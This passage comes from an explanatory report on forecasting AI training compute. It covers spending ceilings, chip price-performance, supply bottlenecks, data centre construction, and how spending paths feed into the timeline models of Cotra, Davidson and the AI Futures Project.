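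This reply assumes that AI has little effect on growth until it becomes transformative. In GATE, growth accelerates much earlier. World output can grow by more than 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. If the model allows for investors' uncertainty, research benefits that go to others, and workers who cannot change jobs, output can still grow by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho do not treat these figures as forecasts, and they consider the 23% growth in 2027 under the model's default settings extremely unlikely.

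But even these rates would not raise the ceiling much in time. Five years of growth at 12% instead of 3% would make it about 1.5 times as high, an increase of 0.18 OOM. Five years at 20% would roughly double it. The reply is therefore mostly right about GDP, even if its assumption about early AI is wrong.

The share of GDP that goes to AI could change much faster than GDP itself, as the rise in American investment in computers and data centres since the end of 2024 shows. If AI systems that were not yet transformative took over a large part of office work, their developers could earn revenue that now goes to other businesses, even if total output did not grow. Suppose one lab had revenue equal to 10% of American GDP and kept to recent proportions, with 58% of revenue going to compute, 60% of compute to research and 10% of research compute to final training runs. It would then spend about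 0.35% of GDP a year on final training runs. Raising their share of research compute to 30% would bring this to about 1% of GDP.

For the next decade or two, a ceiling between 0.1% and 1% of American GDP seems better supported than a fixed 1%. That is about $30 billion to $300 billion in today's money for one training run. The lower end is close to what a project at Apollo's rate of spending would allow, and the upper end requires either a very large lab or a government that pools the industry's chips. A forecast that extends to 2100 should also give some probability to ceilings above 1%, because AI companies could by then receive a much larger share of national income than any company does today.

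## Converting dollars into computing power

A lab that doubles its budget may get much more or much less than twice the compute. It gets more if newer chips do more work per dollar, and less if growing demand from other buyers drives up the price. In the short run it may get little extra compute, because it takes time to make the chips and build a data centre with enough power to run them.

Denain and Wu's formula for the cost of a training run on rented chips can also be used in reverse, to convert dollars into FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. At $2 an hour and 30% utilisation, a dollar buys about 10^18 FLOP. The figure is the same for Grok 4's training run, which cost about $500 million and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the most of any run known to Epoch AI. A forecaster who starts from this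 figure then has to estimate how fast it will grow.

### What a dollar of chips buys

AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66. Epoch AI measured this by dividing the total peak performance of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid. The measure excludes gains from using shorter numbers, such as the one-time gain a lab gets by switching its training from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles the FLOP from the same chip.

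Most of the growth in computing power per dollar came with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chips bought in 2024 provided 23% more computing power per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 provided 91% more than those bought in 2024. For a forecast of one or two years, the launch date of the next chip generation therefore matters more than the average growth rate. The average also comes from only three years of data, with one major change of generation. Epoch AI used a rate of 1.35-fold a year in an earlier analysis of training runs, which differs from the average by 0.2 orders of magnitude over five years.

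Performance per dollar also depends on the supplier. At the end of 2025, a dollar bought 2.3 times as much performance on Nvidia's GB300 as on its H100, and 5.9 times as much on Google's TPU v6e. Part of Google's advantage exists because Epoch AI, like Cottier and colleagues, priced TPUs at cost. A lab that rents TPUs also pays Google's profit margin, so it gets only some of the saving.

These figures cover only chips, not servers, buildings or electricity. The other costs per unit of compute may be falling at a similar rate. In 2025, OpenAI's data centre power grew 3.2-fold, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, while its computing capacity grew 4.5-fold by Epoch AI's estimate, giving it 1.4 times as much compute per watt. If buildings and power equipment cost the same per gigawatt as before, their cost per unit of compute fell nearly as fast as the cost of chips.

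### When many buyers expand at once

If all buyers together double their spending on compute but manufacturers deliver only 1.6 times as much compute, the average price rises by 25%. A lab that doubled its budget then gets 1.6 times the compute. It can get more than that only by raising its budget faster than other buyers do.

Manufacturers cannot respond quickly to larger budgets, because each chip depends on several specialised suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor, and advanced packaging, the process that joins the two, rather than the processors themselves. *The single biggest bottleneck to scaling AI compute* summarises an interview with Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis. He predicts that by 2028 or 2029 the bottleneck will have shifted to ASML, the Dutch company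 that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips.

Scarcity has raised the price of renting a GPU, which rose by about 30% per hour in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. A 30% price rise reduces a year's gain from better chips from 49% to about 15% (1.49 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 1.15). Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, possibly at a large premium. In a 2026 interview, Patel argued that compute prices will rise if the labs outbid everyone else.

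But prices can also fall quickly. By the end of November 2026, sellers had unsold Nvidia servers and rental rates were falling, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. Epoch AI's price-performance trend does not reflect most such swings because it uses a single price for nearly every chip. A forecaster can use that trend for the long run and add about 0.1 OOM of uncertainty, equivalent to a 30% price change, for a temporary shortage or glut. This is small compared with the uncertainty about budgets.

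### How fast supply is growing

The compute in the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new and ChatGPT had just set off a rush for chips. Growth has shown signs of slowing further since 2024, but Epoch AI found that they were not statistically significant. They may also reflect a pause between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. Supply can also jump from one quarter to the next, as when Broadcom shipped about twice as much TPU compute in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

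If compute per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, spending on chips has to grow about 1.7-fold a year for the compute sold to grow 2.5-fold. That matches the growth in cloud companies' capital expenditure, which Epoch AI describes as a fairly steady 70% a year. At that rate, spending of $1 trillion in 2026 would reach about $8 trillion in 2030, or 7% of the world's 2023 output. Anyone who forecasts that supply will keep growing 2.5-fold a year until 2030 therefore has to explain who would pay for it.

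The total stock of AI compute would keep growing even if spending stopped rising, because buyers would still add new and better chips every year. Epoch AI estimates that the stock grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, and 2.6-fold in the most recent year measured. If yearly spending stayed flat after a year of 2.6-fold growth, the stock would grow 1.9-fold in the next year, 1.7-fold in the year after and 1.6-fold in the third, assuming that chips keep improving at 1.49-fold a year and owners retire none of them.

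### Taking a larger share of the world's compute

A lab's computing power can grow faster than the world's supply as long as the lab can take chips from other users. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 are below, in H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same peak speed).

| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11–15% |
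| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6–8% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4–5% |
| Total | 6.13 million | | 38–51% |

The shares are ranges because nobody knows exactly how many chips were running. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. About 16 million were in use if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's share at 10% to 15% and concluded that the five labs together probably used less than half. Its later estimates, used in the table, still support that conclusion unless installation takes about six months.

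Five cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so OpenAI and Anthropic expand mainly by renting chips that those companies could otherwise use themselves or rent to others. Other AI developers, other cloud customers, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social networks use much of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic don't.

If a lab's compute and the world's both grow at constant rates, the lab's share after t years is

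share = starting share × (lab's yearly growth ÷ world's yearly growth)^t

Suppose a lab has 12% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Its compute then grows 4.5-fold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2025, while the world's grows 2.6-fold, the rate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from November 2026. The lab's share rises to 21% after one year and 36% after two, and reaches 50% after about 2.6 years, in the summer of 2028. If it could take no more than half, its growth would then have to slow to the world's rate, from 0.65 to 0.41 OOM a year.

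The date depends heavily on how fast the lab grows:

| Lab's growth per year | Basis | Years from 12% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5× | OpenAI in 2025 | 2.6 |
| 4× | OpenAI's average for 2024 and 2025 | 3.3 |
| 3.5× | OpenAI's plans for 2027 | 4.8 |

OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. The last row is based on the assumptions that this means 12 gigawatts by the end of that year and that compute per watt keeps improving 1.4-fold a year.

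Half of the world's compute is an arbitrary limit, and competition could stop a lab well before it reached that share. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18% of the compute in use at the end of 2025, assuming installation takes three months. If both grew 4.5-fold a year, they would need all of the world's AI compute by early 2029. In Epoch AI's illustration, two labs start with a combined 20% of the world's compute, grow their compute a third faster than the world total, and have about 80% within five years.

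Once the labs can no longer take chips from other users, their compute can grow fourfold a year only if the world's compute does too. With chips improving 1.49-fold a year, total spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. *Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic and argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. If this means a third to a quarter of the current 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, compute would grow 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year, which is about what better chips would provide with little or no growth in spending.

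### How long a training run can usefully last

Labs have also increased training compute by running their chips for longer. Epoch AI found that the length of training runs grew about 1.4-fold a year among 38 of the largest language models since 2020, with an interval of 1.3 to 1.5.

There is an economic argument that this has to stop. Suppose a developer wants to finish a model by a fixed date. An earlier start gives the run more time but commits it to older chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, a cluster of a given price produces effective compute in proportion to

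L × e^(−gL)

where L is the length of the run in years. This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's central estimates were threefold yearly progress in algorithms and 1.35-fold in chips, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Its interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, the longest runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

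The formula gives a soft limit on the length of a training run. A run of six months or a year still produces about 94% of the best result, but this falls to 70% at 18 months and 46% at two years. A developer with a good reason to train for a year would lose little by doing so, but one planning a two-year run could do better by waiting.

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, from a 2023 mentorship programme with Epoch AI, tested an earlier version of this argument on 95 past runs. The longest lasted six months, which exceeded only the strictest of the argument's four limits on run length. That limit, 5.4 months, also assumed that developers would wait for their budgets to grow. But developers did not seem to weigh run length against better chips. The average run used a chip that was two and a half years old and offered about half the performance per dollar of the best one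 available. Runs on more cost-effective chips were no shorter than others.

The critique also explains why developers might ignore the trade-off. New chips come out every year or two, so postponing a run by a few months usually gains nothing. The argument counts the cluster's whole price against one run, although the developer can reuse the chips. The critique rejects the model with more than 95% confidence as a description of past decisions, but it accepts most of the limits as plausible and suggests a rough maximum of six months for runs before 2030.

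These objections weaken the argument about chips more than the argument about algorithms, which account for nearly four fifths of g. Without any progress in chips, the best run length would rise only from 8.6 to 10.9 months. Developers can adopt some new methods mid-run, which would make longer runs more attractive, but they cannot easily change a model's basic design. Most of the evidence also comes from much smaller runs. The critique's group of large runs started at 10^20 FLOP, and Grok 4 used five million times as much. A lab that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a run has more reason to plan its length carefully, and competition gives it a reason to finish sooner.

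If training runs stopped getting longer and clusters kept growing at the same pace, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, or 0.55 orders of magnitude instead of 0.70. By this calculation, longer runs account for about a fifth of recent growth. Epoch AI attributes a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs.

In a model based on amortised cost, this change belongs in the spending forecast, which already includes run length. If longer runs account for a factor of 1.4 in the roughly 3.4-fold yearly growth in the cost of a run, the value of the hardware in use grows only 2.4-fold a year. Once runs stop getting longer, labs would have to increase the value of their clusters 3.4-fold a year to keep spending per run growing at the old rate. Epoch AI suggests that they could build clusters faster or spread a run over several sites.

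### Construction and power

According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. This is close to the 3.6-fold annual growth that clusters would need to sustain if training runs stopped getting longer. The performance of leading AI supercomputers grew more slowly from 2019 to 2025, at 2.5-fold a year, while their cost and power use doubled every year.

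The largest known site is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, but if the trend of the past two years continued, the largest site would have about 5.4 million by then. Known plans therefore imply that the size of the largest site will grow more slowly than it has, unless a developer builds unusually fast or there is a large site not yet known.

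A gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. Epoch AI measures this from the first visible land clearing until the site can draw a gigawatt, using satellite images, building permits and company statements. The dates are approximate. For example, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after it has a roof, or later if the cooling and power equipment is still missing. Build times in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* range from 1 year, which is what xAI planned for Colossus 2, to 3.6 years.

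These delays make the supply of large sites fairly predictable about two years ahead. A site planned to reach a gigawatt by the end of 2028 usually has to be under construction by about now. If labs' budgets rose suddenly in 2027, the extra money would mostly push up the price of existing capacity, and few additional large sites would open before 2029.

Electricity causes some of the delays, because a large site may need new power plants as well as a grid connection. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* expects American AI data centres to use 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Some developers avoid waiting for the grid by generating their own power. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, for example, was to start with on-site gas generators and connect to the grid later. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's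 *AI data centers*, so electricity supply has not yet stopped sites from growing.

### Whether scaling can continue to 2030

In its 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. It examined four possible limits: electric power, chip manufacturing, training data, and what it called the latency wall. The latency wall limits how much computation fits into a training run of a given length, because training consists of many steps that must happen in order, and each takes a minimum time however many chips share the work.

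Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that power and chip production were the biggest obstacles. Epoch AI's later study, *AI in 2030*, also found continued growth feasible. The most credible reasons it gave for a change in the trend were investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a change in how labs develop AI, such as automating research.

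The 2024 projection of a 2 × 10^29 FLOP run is 400 times the size of Grok 4's run. The largest run would have to triple every year from Grok 4's release in July 2025 to reach that size by the end of 2030.

| Growth of the largest run | 2 × 10^29 FLOP reached in |
|---|---|
| 5× a year (trend since 2020) | Spring 2029 |
| 3.6× a year (runs stop getting longer) | Spring 2030 |
| 2.6× a year (same as world compute) | Autumn 2031 |

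At 30% utilisation, such a run would occupy about 14 million H100-equivalents for nine months. That is more than nine times the capacity of Colossus 2 and close to all the AI compute in use at the end of 2025. Power looks manageable. If compute per watt keeps improving 1.4-fold a year, chips as efficient as OpenAI's 2030 fleet would need about 3 gigawatts for the nine-month run, or about 8 gigawatts to finish it in 100 days.

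The number of chips is a harder requirement, because a lab also needs compute for experiments and customers. Nine months on 14 million H100-equivalents is as much computing as a full year on 10.5 million. If research got 60% of the lab's compute that year and final runs got a tenth of that, those 10.5 million would be 6% of the lab's compute, so the lab would need about 175 million H100-equivalents. That is 11 times the world's operating total at the end of 2025. If the world's compute grows 2.6-fold a year until the end of 2027 and yearly spending on chips then stays flat, the world would have about 355 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2029. A lab with half of them could just complete the run in 2030. A lab with a quarter would have to double the share of its compute that goes to final runs.

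The 2024 projection therefore still looks feasible even if investment stops growing after 2027, but only for a lab that dominates the market or concentrates its compute on one model. The projected run would cost $200 billion at Grok 4's cost per FLOP. If performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year until the end of 2030, the cost falls to about $23 billion, or between $13 billion and $37 billion at the two ends of Epoch AI's interval for that growth rate.

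## Putting the spending path into a timeline model

Cotra published her model as a spreadsheet whose inputs anyone can change. The part that turns a spending path into a date takes only a few lines of arithmetic to reproduce. The growth rate of spending matters most if transformative AI needs relatively little compute, and the spending ceiling matters most if it needs a lot. In later models, unlike hers, progress in AI can raise spending, and spending can speed up the discovery of better algorithms.

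### Cotra's model by hand

The spreadsheet's template has these values for 2025 and after:

| Input | Value in 2025 | Change after 2025 | OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion | doubles every 2 years | 0.15 |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 | price of compute halves every 2.5 years | 0.12 |
| Algorithmic gain | 1 | compute needed halves every 2 years | 0.15 |
| Spending ceiling (1% of GDP) | $262 billion | grows 3% a year | 0.01 |

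The spending ceiling is the 2021 figure of $233 billion plus four years of growth. The training requirement is measured in FLOP, assuming 2025 algorithms. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that spending grows at its full rate until it reaches the ceiling and that algorithms can improve without limit.

Take a requirement of 10^31 FLOP:

1. In 2025, $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 10^26.6. The gap is 4.4 OOM.
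2. Affordable effective compute grows by 0.15 + 0.12 + 0.15 = 0.42 OOM a year.
3. Closing the gap takes 4.4 ÷ 0.42, or about ten and a half years. The run becomes affordable in mid-2035, at a cost of about $37 billion.

Now let spending triple every year, which is 0.48 OOM, and leave everything else alone:

1. Affordable effective compute grows by 0.48 + 0.12 + 0.15 = 0.75 OOM a year.
2. After 5.2 years, spending reaches the ceiling, by then $305 billion. Affordable compute is 10^30.5 FLOP, half an OOM short.
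3. From then on, growth is only 0.01 + 0.12 + 0.15 = 0.28 OOM a year, so the last half OOM takes another 1.8 years. The run becomes affordable at the start of 2032.

Tripling therefore brings the date forward by about three and a half years. The run also costs roughly $320 billion, nearly nine times as much as in 2035, because the developer buys the compute before its price falls.

With a requirement of 10^34 FLOP, the gap is 7.4 OOM. If spending doubles every two years, closing it takes 17.6 years, until the middle of 2042. On the tripling path, the developer reaches 10^30.5 FLOP after 5.2 years, but spending has then hit its ceiling, and the remaining 3.5 OOM take a little over 12 years at the slower rate. The two totals match to within a few days because spending that doubles every two years also reaches the ceiling in 2042. Any higher requirement gives identical dates for both paths.

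The table adds a third case, with a ceiling of 0.1% of GDP. Dates are in decimal years, so 2032.0 is the start of 2032.

| Requirement (2025 algorithms) | Doubling every 2 years, 1% ceiling | Tripling every year, 1% ceiling | Tripling every year, 0.1% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^29 FLOP | 2030.7 | 2028.2 | 2028.5 |
| 10^31 FLOP | 2035.4 | 2032.0 | 2035.5 |
| 10^34 FLOP | 2042.6 | 2042.6 | 2046.1 |
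| 10^36 FLOP | 2049.6 | 2049.6 | 2053.1 |

The growth rate matters most for a requirement of around 3 × 10^30 FLOP, where it moves the date by four years. For the two highest requirements, only the ceiling matters, and lowering it tenfold delays arrival by three and a half years. If the ceiling is as low as 0.1%, tripling no longer makes arrival earlier, even at 10^31 FLOP.

A temporary slowdown in spending growth can also leave the forecast date unchanged. If spending triples each year until the end of 2027 and then only doubles, which is roughly what the labs' finances seem to allow, it reaches the 1% ceiling in mid-2031 instead of early 2030. That is still before the run of 10^31 FLOP becomes affordable, so the date remains the start of 2032.

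There is a smaller discrepancy in Cotra's own growth rate. Spending doubles every two years in the template, but a later comparison with other forecasters lists her best guess as two and a half. The longer doubling time delays 10^31 FLOP by about ten months, to 2036.2, and 10^34 FLOP by about sixteen months, to 2043.9.

The same arithmetic applies to each value in Cotra's probability distribution for the requirement. A simple illustrative distribution gives every order of magnitude between 10^28 and 10^38 FLOP the same probability. The chance that affordable compute exceeds the requirement by the start of 2035 is then 28% if spending doubles every two years and 39% if it triples every year. The faster growth moves the median date only 14 months earlier, from early 2040 to the start of 2039, and the probability by 2050 is 81% on both paths. A forecaster should therefore work hardest on the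 growth rate if they care about the next ten years, and on the ceiling if they care about the middle of the century.

Whether the growth rate of spending matters depends on when a requirement becomes affordable, not on its size in FLOP. Spending that doubles every two years reaches the ceiling in 2042, and the growth rate affects every requirement that becomes affordable before then. Faster progress in chips and algorithms brings much higher requirements into that group. If the two together improve by 0.65 OOM a year, as they have recently, the run of 10^34 FLOP becomes affordable in early 2034 with slow spending growth and in mid-2032 with tripling. The growth rate now makes a difference of 20 months, where it made none before, and a ceiling ten times lower delays the run by only a year and a half.

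### Davidson's model, in which AI's success raises spending

In Cotra's model, the budget for 2035 is the same whether or not the AI systems of 2030 turn out to be valuable. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, removes this restriction. Davidson's target is AI that can perform nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He measures progress towards it by the share of those tasks that AI could readily automate, weighted by economic value in 2020. "Readily" means organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work and could do so within a year.

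At each time step, the simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest run and looks up what share of tasks AI can automate with it. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, 10^32 effective FLOP (with 2020 algorithms) is enough to automate 20% of tasks, and 10^36 is enough to automate all of them. Automation raises economic output and speeds up research, which increases spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic quality in the next step. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model's core consists of separate production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research.

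Investment accelerates when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, a point that Davidson calls "wake up". He splits spending on the largest run into two parts:

spending on the largest run = world spending on AI compute × share of it used for the largest run

After wake-up, world spending doubles about every three years, an estimate based on semiconductor sales, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and the growth of munitions production in wartime. Until it reaches a cap, the share used for the largest training run grows much faster, because a company can redirect existing chips more quickly than manufacturers can make new ones. Davidson estimated that this share had room to grow by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude at the time, but would have room for only 1 to 2 by 2030.

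The report gives two inconsistent growth rates for the share, threefold a year and a continuous rate of 72%, which is only about twofold a year. Combined with growth in world spending, these make the cost of the largest run grow 3.8-fold or 2.6-fold a year. The slower rate fits better with the total growth in effective compute that Davidson reports just after wake-up, 0.7 OOM a year. Anyone who copies this input into another model should check which rate they are using.

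Once the share reaches its cap, effective compute grows by about 0.4 OOM a year. In Davidson's rough calculation, 4 OOM separate 20% automation from full automation. A rising share covers 1 OOM quickly, and the other 3 take about eight years at that rate. A more detailed version with more bottlenecks gives 12 years. When he lets AI contribute to research and economic growth, the time falls to five years.

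If GDP growth rises from 3% to 7% a year, growth in spending on the largest training run also rises by four percentage points. Davidson caps spending on that run at about 1% of world GDP, roughly four times Cotra's cap, but his simulations usually reach full automation before spending gets that high.

With Cotra's distribution of training requirements, Davidson's model gives a median of 2043 for full automation, while hers gives 2053. He estimates that faster growth in the share of world output spent on a training run shortens timelines by about two years, and that help from AI systems that are not yet fully capable shortens them by about six, partly because those systems increase spending through economic growth.

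The wake-up threshold is the weakest part of the spending mechanism. Davidson acknowledges that he used "hacky assumptions" instead of modelling investors' incentives. By his conversion, automating 1% of cognitive tasks would add about $0.5 trillion a year to world output, so the 6% threshold corresponds to around $3 trillion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualised revenue of about $108 billion, while six large companies were investing $1 trillion a year in data centres and other capital. Revenue understates what AI could do if every organisation adopted it, so these figures don't prove that investment took off below the threshold. But they suggest that investors respond to what they expect AI to earn, well before it earns most of that money.

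The threshold also behaves oddly when other inputs change. Davidson's code sets the compute needed to automate 6% of tasks by extrapolating from the gap between the requirements for 20% and 100%. If a forecaster raises the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP and keeps the 20% requirement at 10^32, the requirement for 6% falls. Wake-up then comes about two and a half years earlier and spending rises sooner, though there is no obvious economic reason why making the hardest tasks harder should have this effect.

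A simpler way to include the feedback is to tie spending to revenue. Suppose that revenue is proportional to effective compute raised to a power k, and that a lab spends a fixed share of revenue on its largest run. With all growth rates in OOM a year,

spending growth = k × (spending growth + chip growth + algorithmic growth)

and therefore

spending growth = k ÷ (1 − k) × (chip growth + algorithmic growth)

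If chips and algorithms contribute 0.65 OOM a year, spending grows by 0.43 OOM (2.7-fold) a year when k is 0.4 and by 0.65 OOM (about 4.5-fold) a year when k is 0.5. These values of k are illustrative, but they show that feedback makes long forecasts very uncertain, because a slightly stronger link between capability and revenue compounds into a much larger budget.

Physical and financial delays would weaken the feedback. *GATE* includes adjustment costs, which make it more expensive to add computing hardware quickly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between starting a project and releasing the product. Investors unsure of their returns then prefer to scale up one step at a time, waiting to see what each step earns before deciding on the next. If each step takes longer than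 the last, spending grows more slowly even when every product succeeds.

### The compute inputs of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, maintains a model that covers AI research in more detail and the economy in less. The version in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace all of an AI company's programmers. It first extrapolates results on coding tests to estimate how much effective compute such a system would need, whereas Cotra used comparisons with the brain. It then simulates how fast effective compute grows as AI takes over more of the coding.

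Physical compute enters this simulation as a fixed series of yearly values. The forecasters expect its growth to slow as AI companies reach limits on chip production, investment and energy. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a simplified version of the series in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In this version, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. The yearly growth factor then falls steadily from 2 in 2030 to 1.25 in 2058, which approximates the AI Futures series after 2030.

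If chips keep improving 1.49-fold a year, spending must grow about 1.7-fold a year for compute to grow 2.6-fold, and 1.3-fold for compute to double in 2030. By 2049, compute in the series grows no faster than it would with a flat budget. Because of this slowdown, a lab in 2040 would have about 1/28 as much compute as it would if 2.6-fold growth had continued from 2030.

The series has slower growth over the next few years than the leading labs have had recently. If a lab's compute grew fourfold a year from the start of 2026 to the start of 2029, as OpenAI's did on average in 2024 and 2025, it would end with 3.6 times as much as at 2.6-fold growth. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from an earlier scenario by the same group, projected that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year until the end of 2027. This combined 2.25-fold annual growth in world compute with a 1.5-fold annual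 increase in the company's share of it.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) adds two other ways of estimating the effective compute an Automated Coder would need, by extrapolating either how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies or the leading company's revenue. It does not revise the compute series, which dates from December 2025, although Halstead had since come to expect more capital expenditure. The revenue method does not change the series either. METR points out that neither its own model nor the AI Futures Model includes the effects of AI on the wider economy that could in turn speed up AI progress. A simulated company therefore buys no extra chips even if its revenue is ten times higher than expected.

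Slower growth in later years stretches the distribution of dates. In the December 2025 version, Lifland gave a 10% probability of an Automated Coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The AI Futures Project told a reader that one reason for the long tail is that compute and the number of researchers grow more slowly the further the model projects. If an Automated Coder doesn't arrive while budgets are still growing quickly, each further order of magnitude takes much longer.

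### Budgets and algorithmic progress

Cotra's arithmetic treats algorithmic progress as independent of spending, so a lab that stops increasing its budget still gets better algorithms at the old rate. This is probably wrong, since algorithmic research depends on experiments that use compute. AI 2027 forecasts that the leading company will use 35% of its compute for experiments, more than for training the models it releases.

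Economists often describe research with an equation in which progress depends on effort and on how much people have already discovered. In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, the effort is experimental compute, E, and A is the algorithmic gain:

dA/dt is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ describes how much faster research goes with more compute, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. This rate can stay constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so in the long run

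growth of algorithmic gain = (λ ÷ β) × growth of experimental compute

With flat spending on experiments, algorithms would still improve for as long as chips got cheaper, but more slowly than before.

This means a slowdown in spending causes a longer delay than it does in Cotra's model. Suppose compute for both training and experiments grows by 0.5 OOM a year and λ ÷ β is 1, so algorithms also improve by 0.5 OOM a year. A gap of 5 OOM then takes five years to close. If compute growth halves and algorithms keep improving at the old rate, their combined growth falls from 1 to 0.75 OOM a year, and the gap takes 6.7 years to close. If algorithmic progress halves too, it takes ten years.

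Models differ in how strongly research depends on compute. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models the pace of research as proportional to the square root of the compute devoted to it, so half the compute gives 71% of the pace. METR gives compute between 65% and 88% of the combined weight of compute and labour, and describes its inputs as educated guesses. In a model discussed in *How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute*, experimental compute has almost all the weight once AI does much of the research. There is little direct evidence for these numbers, because labs have increased their compute and their research staff at the same time.

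### What a compute slowdown could do to AI progress

Whitfill and colleagues used the research equation to estimate how much AI progress would slow if compute grew more slowly. They measured progress by time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete with a given success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months.

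Their argument starts from two observations, which they call stylised facts: the time horizon has grown at a constant rate, and so has the compute that labs use for research and training. The derivation then has four steps:

1. Time horizon depends on effective training compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic gain. Its growth rate equals the combined growth rate of these two, multiplied by an elasticity, which is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%.
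2. In the long run, algorithmic gain grows at λ ÷ β times the growth rate of experimental compute.
3. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of research compute, both grow at the same rate as the total. This gives: growth of time horizon = elasticity × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute.
4. Since the horizon and research compute both grew at constant rates, the elasticity must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

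To forecast, they need only the past ratio between the two growth rates:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

They tested the constant elasticity on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms, so differences in time horizon should come mostly from training compute. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and tests. Correcting for models trained on an inefficient ratio of data to model size raised this to 95%. The estimated elasticity was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and they do not consider the test decisive.

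They built a series of OpenAI's spending on research compute from 2018 to 2025, using its non-profit tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They converted the dollars into FLOP by reversing the method of Cottier and colleagues, which involved guesses about the chips, their prices and their utilisation. For later years, they used OpenAI's forecast of compute spending up to 2030, reported by The Information in September 2025. After 2030, they held spending growth at its 2029 to 2030 rate. They also assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018. In the resulting path, compute stays close to the old trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows.

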